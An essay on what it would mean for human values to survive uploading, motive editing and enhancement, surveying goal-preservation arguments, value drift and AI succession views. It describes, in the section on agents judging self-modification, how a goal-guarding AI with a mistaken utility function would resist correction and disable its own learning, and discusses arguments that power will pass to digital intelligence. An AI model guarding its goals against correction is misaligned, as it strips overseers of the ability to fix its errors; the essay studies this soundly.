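# What it would mean for human values to survive radical self-modification

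## The question, its terms and five test cases

People have always changed their own minds through schooling, prayer, medicine and argument. Radical self-modification would go well beyond these. It could raise a person's intelligence far above any present human's, move a mind from a brain to a computer, or directly alter what someone wants. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have discussed such changes for decades. One question they face is what would have to be true of the resulting beings for human values to have survived in them, whether those beings are people who have edited themselves this deeply or other minds that have taken their place.

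Ruth, a hypothetical hospice nurse of fifty-five, cares about her brother, about telling patients the truth, and about nobody dying alone on her ward. A clinic scans her brain and runs the copy on a computer. The copy wakes up with Ruth's memories and asks after her brother. A year later the copy adds memory and speed to her mind. She can now read a medical library in an afternoon, and she comes to think that some of what she used to call honesty was only bluntness. Then she starts changing her motives. Grief slows her down, so she weakens it. Months later she also weakens the attachments that caused it, which have begun to feel odd without the grief. She ends up calm and brilliant and spends her days studying the geometry of knots. She still remembers the ward but no longer cares about the people dying there.

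Most people would say that Ruth lost her values at some point. It is much harder to say whether she lost them at the scan, when her view of honesty shifted, at the first edit, or only at the last. Someone might also argue that she never lost them, because she chose every change herself.

### Ways to change a mind

Ruth went through all the main kinds of radical self-modification. Enhancement adds to what a mind can do without deliberately changing its motives. Direct editing of motives makes a person start or stop wanting something without first giving them a reason. Uploading copies a mind from a brain and runs the copy, called an upload, on a computer.

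The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes several ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to a single neuron, learn its behavior and take over from it, until no neurons remain. A nondestructive scan would leave the brain intact, so the person and the upload would both exist afterwards.

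Nobody can upload a person yet, or even a fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that no method had recorded the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Complete wiring diagrams of fruit fly brains do exist, and in September 2026 hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how they worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons, but it lacks their exact strength and delay, among much else. Stanford University has announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train one AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100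 people, which falls far short of copying any one of them. The expert forecasts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) put uploads, if they ever come, in the distant future or after AI that matches people in all areas, though AI could also speed up the work.

Growing up changes what people care about too. A child who lives for football becomes an adult who lives for a family, and nobody mourns the child's values. Speed is one reason to treat Ruth's changes differently. Ten years of adolescence give parents and friends time to resist the changes, and bad experiences time to correct them, while a mind on fast hardware might change as much in a week. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, counts greater speed among the advantages of digital minds, along with two powers that no child has: changing one's own motivational system and copying oneself.

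Upbringing and argument have to work through what a person sees and thinks, and she can argue back. Direct access to motives matters because it lets an edit bypass that process.

Self-modification can also change a mind more than growing up does. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) places all biological minds in a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds, and growing up never takes a person outside that corner. In the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala lists some of the limits that keep people there: they cannot rewrite their desires, each mind is separate from the others, and nobody can copy the best workers. He expects that once those limits are gone, competition will favour minds that most of us would no longer call human. He compares this to a 1967 experiment in which a virus's RNA, which only had to copy itself, shrank from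 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations. The analogy is only suggestive, since people, unlike RNA, can see such a process coming and may try to stop it.

Copying can change the values of a population even if every mind keeps its own. Imagine a hundred uploads, of whom ninety-nine dislike the idea of copying themselves and one likes it. That one makes ten copies, and in each later round it and all its copies make ten more each. After three rounds, 1,331 minds like copying and ninety-nine don't, so the share that likes it has risen from 1 per cent to 93 per cent. Robin Hanson foresaw something like this in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he argued that fast and cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. It would be a case of value drift, a change in values that nobody chose or approved as a whole.

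### What counts as a value

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and is disposed to stand by, which excludes means and passing wants. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman borrow a similar idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treats values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Their example is someone picking a restaurant for an evening with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open, and it should allow the closeness the person wants with the friend. Only the closeness is a value, because the restaurant being open matters only as a means to spending the evening there.

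Wanting something, even badly, is different from valuing it. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks there is any reason to act on the desire. These are first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something.

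People also have desires about their desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish she didn't. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher Watson is answering, thought these second-order desires show which desires are truly a person's own. Watson objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. It adds another desire to the conflict, and the person may not care which one prevails. Adding third-order or fourth-order desires repeats the problem.

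Watson replaces it with a judgement of worth. The person thinks that something is good or worth doing, and wants it partly for that reason. Her values are the ends and principles that she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Watson admits that crediting most people with such a worked-out view is something of a fiction. He also links values to conduct. If a supposed value never moved someone to act, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it.

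Someone editing Ruth's mind could therefore change it at different depths. The editor could give her a craving for sweets, or a wish to have that craving, without changing anything she thinks worthwhile. Changing what she judges to be good seems much more serious. But these layers are not fully separate because, as Watson himself explains, some values depend on appetites and feelings. People value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and most would feel they had lost something if hunger disappeared and tasteless capsules kept them fed. When Ruth weakened her grief, she thought she was removing an unpleasant emotion, but she may have been taking away something her love for her brother depended on.

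### A person, a species and what they value

A successor is any later being that takes the place of present humans, whether a modified person, an upload, a descendant or a designed mind. Asking whether "we" survive in our successors combines several questions that can have different answers.

Suppose the edited Ruth outlives everyone else. One person has survived (if she is still Ruth), but the species has died out and nobody is left who cares about the things people used to care about. Or suppose that in five hundred years the Earth is full of healthy human beings, all born to human mothers, whose rulers have bred and trained them to care only about rank. The species is doing well, but everyone alive today has died and, on most views, nearly everything they valued has been lost. Now suppose instead that the last humans die childless and leave behind machines that love their friends, keep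 their promises and look after one another much as people did. No person has survived, and neither has the species, but it is at least natural to say that some human values have.

Chalmers uses an example to draw a similar distinction for individuals. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same character and conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even though someone exactly like him would still be alive.

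"Humanity's values" is a loose phrase, because people value many things and those things conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about deliberately divisive questions, including what to tell someone who is considering an abortion. One answer was to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any agenda. Another was to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Both are worth caring about, but an adviser can't always do both. The sample covers one country at one time, so the full range of human values must be wider. These differences make survival harder to define. If one side's values spread to everyone, something that people really do value would survive, but a great deal would also be lost.

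### Rules for saying when values survive

A criterion of survival is a rule for deciding when a successor still carries its predecessors' values. Under the simplest criterion, exact sameness, values survive only if their content is unchanged. This is the baseline for four other criteria.

On the descent account, values survive in whatever beings come from us by birth, teaching or design. On the psychological continuity account, they survive through an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. On the reflective endorsement account, they survive a change if the person approves of it after thinking it over. On the idealised extrapolation account, they survive if our successors want what we would want if we knew more, thought better and had the character we wish for. The best-known version of this last account is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal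 that an AI act on the wishes that humanity's idealised selves would share.

### Five test cases

A criterion that sounds sensible when stated briefly can still lead to strange results when applied to particular beings. The cases below test different parts of the question.

In the case of the faithful upload, a woman goes through destructive scanning and nobody alters her motives. The upload is what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph, meaning that for every neuron in the old brain, some element of the program gives the same output for the same input. It remembers her childhood, loves the people she loved and answers any moral question as she would, all for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast it with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary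 leaves out, would most likely make one up. The upload would find the memory or report that there was none. The case also assumes that the upload is conscious. Chalmers thinks that a good enough copy would be, while those who hold that consciousness is essentially biological disagree.

The small-steps case starts with a man who lives for his children. After a bad week, he edits his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Sotala describes how this could go on: once he is happier, a little more happiness seems reasonable, and permanent bliss no longer looks so bad. Suppose the man approves two hundred edits in all, each after a week of thought, knowing exactly what it will do and under no pressure from anyone. By the end he is always content, and news that his children are hungry does not interest him. The man who made the first edit would have hated this outcome, but he never had the chance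 to reject it, because the man who approved the last edit had already been changed by the other 199.

In the case of the contented convert, a journalist has spent her life exposing corrupt officials. The officials put a drug in her water or, in another version, work on her for months with expertly tailored persuasion. She did not agree to this and would have fought it. Afterwards she values loyalty to the government, explains why calmly and fluently, pities the bitter woman she used to be, and turns down an antidote. Watson notes that drink or a strong craving can colour someone's judgement for an hour, and that the person will regret it in a cool moment. The convert has no such regret, because she holds her new values even in her cool moments.

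The incomprehensible advanced self is the result of centuries of enhancement, begun by people who wanted to understand more. It devotes itself to an activity for which no human language has a word. It reports that this is what love and curiosity were leading to all along, but no present human could follow the explanation. Watson remarks that a being with no appetite for food or drink could never fully understand why we value dining, and that sex must seem grotesque to a being without sexual desire. Present humans may be similarly unable to understand what the advanced self values. Or it may have lost everything we cared about and be mistaken about its own history, and we could not tell which of the two had happened.

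The last case is the stranger with our values. Humanity dies out and leaves no descendants, machines or records. Much later, in another galaxy, a species evolves that keeps promises, mourns its dead, tells jokes and quarrels about fairness in ways we would recognise. Its values can match ours as closely as we like, but humans had no causal role in producing the species or its values.

### Why an AI needs an answer

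An alignment target is what an AI's makers build it to serve or bring about. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more technically as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function (a formula for scoring how well a model does) and then approximately optimise in training. They argue against aiming only at what the operator asks for, because a model that faithfully helps one party win votes may, under competition, produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to find out what is true. They propose asking people about their values, working out which of these values those people consider wiser in a given situation, and training the model on the result.

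Any such record shows what people valued when someone asked them. That may be good enough for an AI that gives advice this year. But a powerful AI that is still operating while people rewrite their motives also needs a rule about which changes to follow.

Suppose such an AI is meant to serve Ruth's values, and she asks it to help with her last edit. If it serves whatever she wants now, it helps, and from the next day on it serves a woman who cares about knots. If it serves what she cared about on the ward, it refuses, and Ruth can fairly complain that it is working for somebody who no longer exists. Refusing everyone in this way risks lock-in, where one set of values is fixed so firmly that later people cannot revise it. Developers face this choice even if they leave it out of the design, because an AI that simply follows its users' current wishes already treats whatever people come to want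 as the rightful replacement for what they valued before, even when the AI itself persuaded them to want it.

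## Whether values must stay exactly the same

The strictest criterion for the survival of values is that they stay exactly the same. Few people would require this of their grandchildren's values, but theorists of artificial agents take the criterion more seriously, because an agent with a definite goal seems to have a good reason to want its later self to keep that goal unchanged.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

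The best-known version of the reasoning is in Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave at an AI conference the year before. He begins with an agent that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The agent can rewrite its own software, so it can change its goal. It is intelligent enough to foresee that a new goal would steer everything it did from then on, and it compares the possible futures by the goal it has now. Under these assumptions, changing the goal will nearly always look like a mistake to the agent. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that picks up the goal of burning books from an arsonist. Its later self would destroy the books its present self wants to keep, so the present self should refuse the change.

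The argument depends on demanding premises. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* applies it only to an agent that is "purely fixated" on maximising one function and can predict that an action would alter that function. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) also limits it to final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, since any sensible agent drops a subgoal when it finds a better way to reach its final goals. But Bostrom thinks that for software minds, which might copy themselves and swap memories and skills, keeping the same final goals could be a key part of survival. That would make exact sameness a natural criterion for uploads.

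Both writers allow exceptions. Storing a goal takes memory, so an agent might delete any part of it that it never expects to use. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see this, to deter them. Bostrom adds that an agent may have goals about its own goals, as people often do, such as wanting to become compassionate.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the last premise, that the agent judges the future by its present goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent breaks no rule of means-end reasoning when it abandons a goal. Once it has dropped the goal, it has no reason to take the means to it, so it never neglects a goal that it has. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied by adapting one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button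 on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint it. The critic argues that if she decides not to press the button, she goes wrong at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

The critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue. But if she only wants to achieve whatever goals she has at the time, she can give this one up. Rationality alone doesn't determine which kind of agent she is, so the objection is a serious one for anyone who expects every possible intelligence to protect its goals. People's values, however, are mostly about the world. Ruth wants her brother to be safe, and a future where he is in danger would be no better if she no longer minded.

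### Three ways of judging a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined. In their model, an agent has a utility function, which scores how well things are going at each step from 0 to 1, and a policy, its rule for choosing actions. At every step, the agent acts on the world and can choose a new utility function or policy for the next step. It rates each option by adding up the scores it expects from then on, giving later scores less weight.

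At step t, an agent has a utility function uₜ and a policy πₜ that chooses its actions. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then, so it scores step t with uₜ₊₁. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, uₜ, and assumes that πₜ will keep choosing its actions however it changes itself. A realistic agent also uses uₜ, but correctly predicts that its changed self will follow a new policy, πₜ₊₁.

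Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets the program, by typing the right command, replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it has ten games left and its present function gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If it keeps this function, it will play properly and win eight games, but if it switches, it will stop trying to win and will win only one, by luck. Without the discount on later games, the three kinds of agent would score the choice as follows.

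| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to play | Keep | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either, with the same result | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 8 | 1 | Keeps |

The ignorant agent may switch by accident, and then the eight wins that it was counting on become one.

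Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its present utility function. Their proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. If the agent's policy is the best possible by its original utility function, the agent won't switch to one that would do worse in some situation it might meet, because that would lower the expected score. The next policy is therefore also the best by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, because the theorem only rules out changes that make its later choices worse. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, and it assumes that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification itself.

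"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the agent's original utility function. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since that function is also their measure of performance. If the designers got the function wrong, the agent will resist correction and could lock in their mistakes. An agent whose function is supposed to improve as it learns may even turn off the learning. Similarly, a person who protected her values this well from the age of fifteen would still have the same values at sixty.

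The distinction between the agents is still useful. The officials who drugged the journalist could point out that she now rates her life highly, so she benefited by hedonistic scoring, even though by realistic scoring she lost nearly everything she had worked for. The argument for keeping one's goals depends on realistic scoring, which most people use when they imagine the drug in their own water.

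### Agents that choose imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it only comes close. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choice falls short of the best possible total utility by no more than a small amount, ε. The total is discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the step before, and the most any agent can get is 1/(1−γ). After t steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss is the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1−γ), so the loss can grow exponentially with t until it reaches that maximum.

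Discounting makes this possible. Let γ be 0.9, so that the most an agent can get is 10, and let the permitted error ε be 0.1. Suppose an agent does everything right for forty-four steps, handing over at each step to a slightly different version of itself, and then does everything wrong for ever. Measured from step forty-five, the loss is the whole 10. Measured from the first step, it is only about 0.097, because it is so far in the future. That is within the permitted error, so the agent could begin this sequence and still count as very nearly perfect.

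Limited knowledge doesn't have this effect. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too steep a discount on the future. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in utility, however long it runs. With an error of 0.01 and the same γ, that is 0.2 out of 10. Such an agent never makes a change that looks worse to it, so its initial error does not grow. The fixed loss can still be large, since an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs could reduce its utility by as much as 1.65 out of 10.

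These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its changes don't directly affect the world or earn any reward or penalty. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent runs forever and discounts the future exponentially. They also put a strict limit on the size of the errors, though real errors would vary, and treat the agent as separate from its surroundings. The loss matters only to someone who cares about the later steps for their own sake and discounts them as a convenience, because anyone who really cares as little about step forty-five as the discount implies has lost no more than ε.

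The result should still worry a person who hopes to keep her values unchanged through hundreds of edits. People choose imperfectly and tend to give the distant future little weight. Wanting to keep the same values would not be enough if she sometimes made small mistakes about which edits were safe.

### What a person would have to keep

All these agents have a utility function that someone could write down and compare with a later one. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a "utility function slot". They could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the instruction was unchanged. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, but grants that this may be an important point of dispute. In this view, their beliefs, values, heuristics and ways of thinking are "a jumbled, interconnected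 mess", so there is nothing to hold fixed while the rest improves. Ruth ran into this problem when weakening her grief also weakened some of her love.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a biological explanation for the messiness of human values. Organisms tell good from bad through many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and work at different levels and in different contexts. On this view, no single utility function could combine them all.

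An economist might answer that people should acquire a utility function. Omohundro appeals to a theorem that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising one. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Bostrom is less worried about incoherence, at least in beliefs, because an agent that rarely meets anyone ready to exploit it loses little. But if the driver does want to be consistent, he has to give up at least one of his preferences. There are three ways to give up exactly one, and each leaves him with a different favourite city. If his values must stay exactly the same, he can't do any of these and so can't become consistent. Most people probably have inconsistent preferences like his about something more important than cities.

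People also welcome some changes to their values. Bostrom notes that someone who doesn't much like children may still decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Perhaps she already wanted to become a person who cares like that, or wanted the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it. Either way her values will change, and if survival requires them to stay exactly the same, the old ones will not have survived.

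The criterion is easy to apply to most of the test cases. The faithful upload keeps her values, while the contented convert loses hers, and so does the father who edits himself into permanent contentment. The stranger with our values passes if the match is close enough, because values can have the same content without any link to humanity. Several of these verdicts are plausible. But Ruth's copy fails as soon as she decides that some of her honesty was only bluntness, even though she seems to have learned something about honesty rather than stopped valuing it.

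### From one song to something like music

Whether a value seems to have changed can also depend on how broadly someone describes it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Robin Hanson put this problem to the AI researcher Katja Grace. Somebody who loves a particular song might not mind if it disappeared, as long as people still liked hip hop. She might accept the end of hip hop if people still liked music, and even the end of music if people enjoyed something like it that was complex and difficult and left room for skill and expression. Hanson was bothered that he could find no principle for deciding where to stop.

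If she values the song, her value may die out within a few decades, but if she values the last item in the series, it could last for a million years among beings without ears. She may never have decided between these descriptions, because nothing in her life depended on it. Nobody has yet had to choose between music and whatever might replace it. Hanson made a similar point about inferring people's values from their choices, which give fairly precise information about options close to the ones they have faced and very little about distant ones.

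### When the old terms stop applying

Learning a better model of the world can be enough to make an agent's goal unclear. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of what exists and what states the world can be in. If the goal refers to things that the new model doesn't contain, the agent can no longer tell what would count as success. De Blanc's first example is an agent meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so the agent needs some way to translate its goal.

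He works through a simpler case in full. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. Then it discovers there are five cells. Its target could now be the fifth cell, which seems the obvious choice because it is the new right-hand end, or the fourth, which is three steps from the left-hand end, as the old target was.

De Blanc matches the two models by their structure. A computer searches for the pairing of old and new cells that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about where the agent will move and what it will see. The search paired the two left ends, the two right ends and the two second cells, and it paired the new fourth cell with the old third. The new middle cell had no partner, so it counted as about half the old second cell and half the old third. This translation preserves the goal of standing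 at the right-hand end, giving the new end cell a utility of 1 and the others 0.

The method preserves other goals less well. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. Under the same pairing, the new second cell is worth 1 and the new middle cell is worth about 0.5, so the agent now has some reason to stand in a cell that did not exist in its old model. The result also can't be compared with an exact copy of the old goal, because that goal was defined for only four cells. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states.

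He adds that people face ontological crises too. Ruth cares that nobody dies alone on her ward. Imagine that her patients are now uploads. One of them saves a copy of herself at noon, talks to nobody for an hour and then stops running for good. The clinic starts the noon copy, which feels fine. Ruth has to decide whether somebody has just died alone, a question she never faced on the old ward. Either answer adds something to her value. If she refuses to add anything, she can no longer use the principle to decide what to do for her patients. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the incomprehensible advanced self. If its model of the world has no place for our terms, nobody can check whether its values are exactly the same as ours.

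### Whether a core could stay fixed

The best reply is to require less, perhaps only that some core content stays the same while the details change. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace takes roughly this position. She is happy to change which foods she enjoys, but she doesn't want to lose the underlying value of having food that she enjoys. She thinks that instrumental values have changed a lot over history, while core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. In a later conversation, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people worshipped Apollo partly for practical reasons, so a worshipper who learned that there was no practical benefit would not mind stopping. If that is right, many apparent changes in values were only changes in means, which a criterion about values can ignore.

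Hanson doubts the history, saying that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do, and that most people did not see their attitudes to marriage, children, nation and war as just means to an end. Neither side gives much evidence in these conversations, so whether the core is stable remains an open question. Hanson's other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that people often can't tell which of their goals are fundamental. They may want profits in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make profits, and Grace agrees that they often don't know which. Someone who wanted to protect her core values from an edit would therefore first have to work out what they are.

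Suppose Ruth manages this and writes her core down. If she writes that nobody should die alone on her ward, she can't move to another hospital without losing it. If she writes that she values absorbing, difficult activities that call for skill, then the woman who studies knots and has forgotten her patients still has the same core. An intermediate description, such as "caring about people who are suffering", works better. It survives the change in her view of honesty but not the last edits, as most people would want. The reply therefore improves on requiring values to stay exactly the same. But Ruth chose the right level of generality because she already knew which changes she thought were losses, so the core can't serve as independent evidence that they were.

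She would also need to fix how much each item counts. Suppose the old Ruth and the new one both care about suffering people and geometry. The old Ruth would give up a year of geometry for an hour with a dying patient, while the new one would leave the patient to do an hour of geometry. Their lists are identical, but they would run a hospital very differently. Fixing the weights exactly would rule out ordinary changes, such as caring more about family and less about work after an illness. If the weights can move a little, someone has to decide how far, because the list doesn't specify it.

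## Whether descent from humans is enough

Many people would say that something of theirs lives on in their family, however much their grandchildren differ from them. The descent criterion extends this thought to every successor that comes from us by birth, teaching or design. To apply it, nobody has to decide how broadly to describe an old value or how much weight it must keep. Ruth meets the criterion even after her last edit, when she cares only about knots, and so would any machine she built.

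People who like the idea that descent from humans is enough have meant at least three things by it. Some ask only for a causal chain from us to the successor. Hanson has suggested that our deepest value is winning at natural selection, in which case thriving descendants are what we have always wanted. The computer scientist Richard Sutton treats kinship with our successors as something we can choose to recognise or refuse.

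### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing about machines as our offspring in the 1980s. His article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, describes two inheritances. One is DNA, which has been evolving for at least three billion years. The other is everything that animals with nervous systems learn and pass on by example, and later by language. Moravec expected the second to outgrow the first. Once the minds we build match our own, he thought, culture could continue without human biology, and our descendants would design "their yet smarter progeny".

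In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that intelligent machines will learn our skills and "share our goals and values", and that we can therefore see them as children of our minds. This combines a claim about the machines' origin with a claim about their goals. If they do share our goals, our values survive by almost any criterion, so descent matters as a separate criterion only if they don't.

Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, takes up Moravec's phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) and argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants". By a person's "genes" he means anything in her that encodes her behaviour and that of her descendants, and he thinks most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. AI developers are now giving their systems tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, law, liberty and much else. When those systems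 help build better ones, they will tend to pass on the same features.

He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants would one day dominate. Nobody lives in space yet, he argues, so all future space dwellers would descend from people on Earth, and it makes no evolutionary sense to take sides against them. That is a fair reply to anyone who favours Earth for its own sake, but it doesn't address worries about what the space dwellers will care about. In one of the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Mowshowitz imagines them giving up music and art, growing powerful and coming back to rule the rest of us.

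Hanson's definition of genes also requires more than a causal chain. A machine that expressed none of our tendencies would carry none of our "genes" in his sense, however many people had worked on it. So we can't call an AI a descendant in this sense without checking whether it expresses any of our tendencies.

Others don't accept that building something makes it a descendant. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates two groups who both expect humans to give way to something else. One wants transformed versions of ourselves, such as uploads, while the other would let newly built machines displace us, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. Torres opposes both and expects our species to die out either way. James Hughes, who has advocated human enhancement for decades, welcomes gradual enhancement. In his example, a woman with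 a neural prosthesis for dementia is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes and grieves. But Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, wants machine minds to earn legal standing slowly, because they could come from a far larger range of possible minds than mammalian evolution has produced. He treats ancestry as evidence, and trusts the enhanced woman because her history makes it likely that she still cares about what her neighbours care about.

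### The paperclip maker and the stranger

Suppose Clippy's programmers succeed, and the robot turns the solar system into paperclips. Humans designed it, wrote its goal and perhaps trained it on their libraries. If a causal chain from humans is all that matters, human values have survived in a solar system of paperclips. By the same standard, they have not survived in the stranger with our values, because humans had no part in producing it. Most people would find the first conclusion absurd, but the second is easier to defend.

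In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson replies that the paperclip case is a cartoonish extreme and that he can't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour such a machine. He may be right about the odds, but a criterion has to give a sensible answer even if the machine does get built, and the descent criterion doesn't. When Mowshowitz pressed him, Hanson added that he would be disappointed by a future of vast uniformity, because the universe already looks like that and he hopes for something better. He would therefore judge those descendants partly by what they were like, not by ancestry alone.

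Using descent alone as the test has a practical advantage, because good records would show that the advanced self grew out of human beings even if it were incomprehensible and nobody could compare its aims with ours. But the records would look the same if it had lost everything we cared about.

### Winning at natural selection

Hanson has a deeper argument for valuing descendants who differ from us. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he returns to the problem that our values are vague about unfamiliar situations. To work out what we value in them, we could look at our past actions, our intuitions about particular cases, the principles that roughly fit those intuitions, or the causes that gave us the intuitions.

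Someone who looks at the causes has to decide which to embrace and which to reject as random error. At one extreme, she embraces them all, including the accidents of mood and wording that once swayed a decision. At the other, she sees herself mainly as a product of genetic and cultural selection, and takes succeeding under that selection as her core value. Anything about her that won't help her descendants be selected in the long run then counts as a "random error" to detect and remove. Most people are somewhere in between, but Hanson can find no principle for deciding where to stop. Embracing every accident seems hard to accept, so he is tempted by the other extreme, though he admits that it may feel awkward.

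It would feel very awkward to Ruth. Her patients will have no more children, and sitting with them at night does little for her own descendants. Such kindness may help a community hold together and grow, in which case she can keep it. Otherwise she should root it out, along with most of what she would have said made her life worth living.

A reader of the post offered a sharper objection, which compares two possible futures. In one, our descendants become small rodents without higher intelligence. An alien race likes them, carries them around the galaxy and will keep them from going extinct for millions of years. In the other, our descendants stay intelligent, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents do far better by the standard of natural selection, yet the reader expects Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants. If he does, he cares about what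 his descendants are like as well as about having them, and it makes sense to ask whether he would also like them to be honest or kind.

Hanson's best defence is that he counts culture as well as DNA. Rodents with no language have lost nearly all of their cultural inheritance, so they are not winning. But culture can also spread without preserving anything we care about. Suppose the aliens love an advertising jingle from the 1980s and keep playing it on every ship after the last human has died. By the standard of selection, the jingle would be more successful than Plato's works. Hanson could reply that a jingle is too small a part of us to count, but he would then need a view about which parts do count, and the appeal to selection was supposed to make that unnecessary.

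He also moves too quickly from the lack of a principled stopping place to one of the extremes. No principle fixes the day a child becomes an adult, but nobody concludes that everyone is a child. The simplest reply, from another reader, is that a person can admit that her values are accidents of biology, time and place and still apply them to distant futures because they are hers. Selection explains why she has them, but she doesn't have to care about what they were selected for, just as a farmer's daughter doesn't have to care about farming, even if her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm.

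Another answer from Hanson, which Lantz also paraphrases, is that a creature whose main loyalty is to its lineage will outcompete one that is loyal to its present form, because the first is willing to adapt. It is plausible that the future will therefore belong to beings who care about little except their lineage, but that doesn't give us a reason to be glad of it.

### Succession and kinship by choice

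Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He gave his argument about succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
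3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to digital intelligence or to augmented humans.

The steps are debatable. People might later agree on limits that they would not agree on today, and clever people don't always end up in charge. But even if all four steps are true, they establish only who will hold power, not what the new holders will want. They could lead to Clippy, or to the faithful upload and a million of her friends. Sutton himself grants that succession could turn out well or badly, and Patel accepted all four steps and was still worried.

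People can also believe that something is inevitable without approving of it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI lab says that people can no longer stop superintelligence and that he sees no future other than rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. "It's not my preferred outcome," he says.

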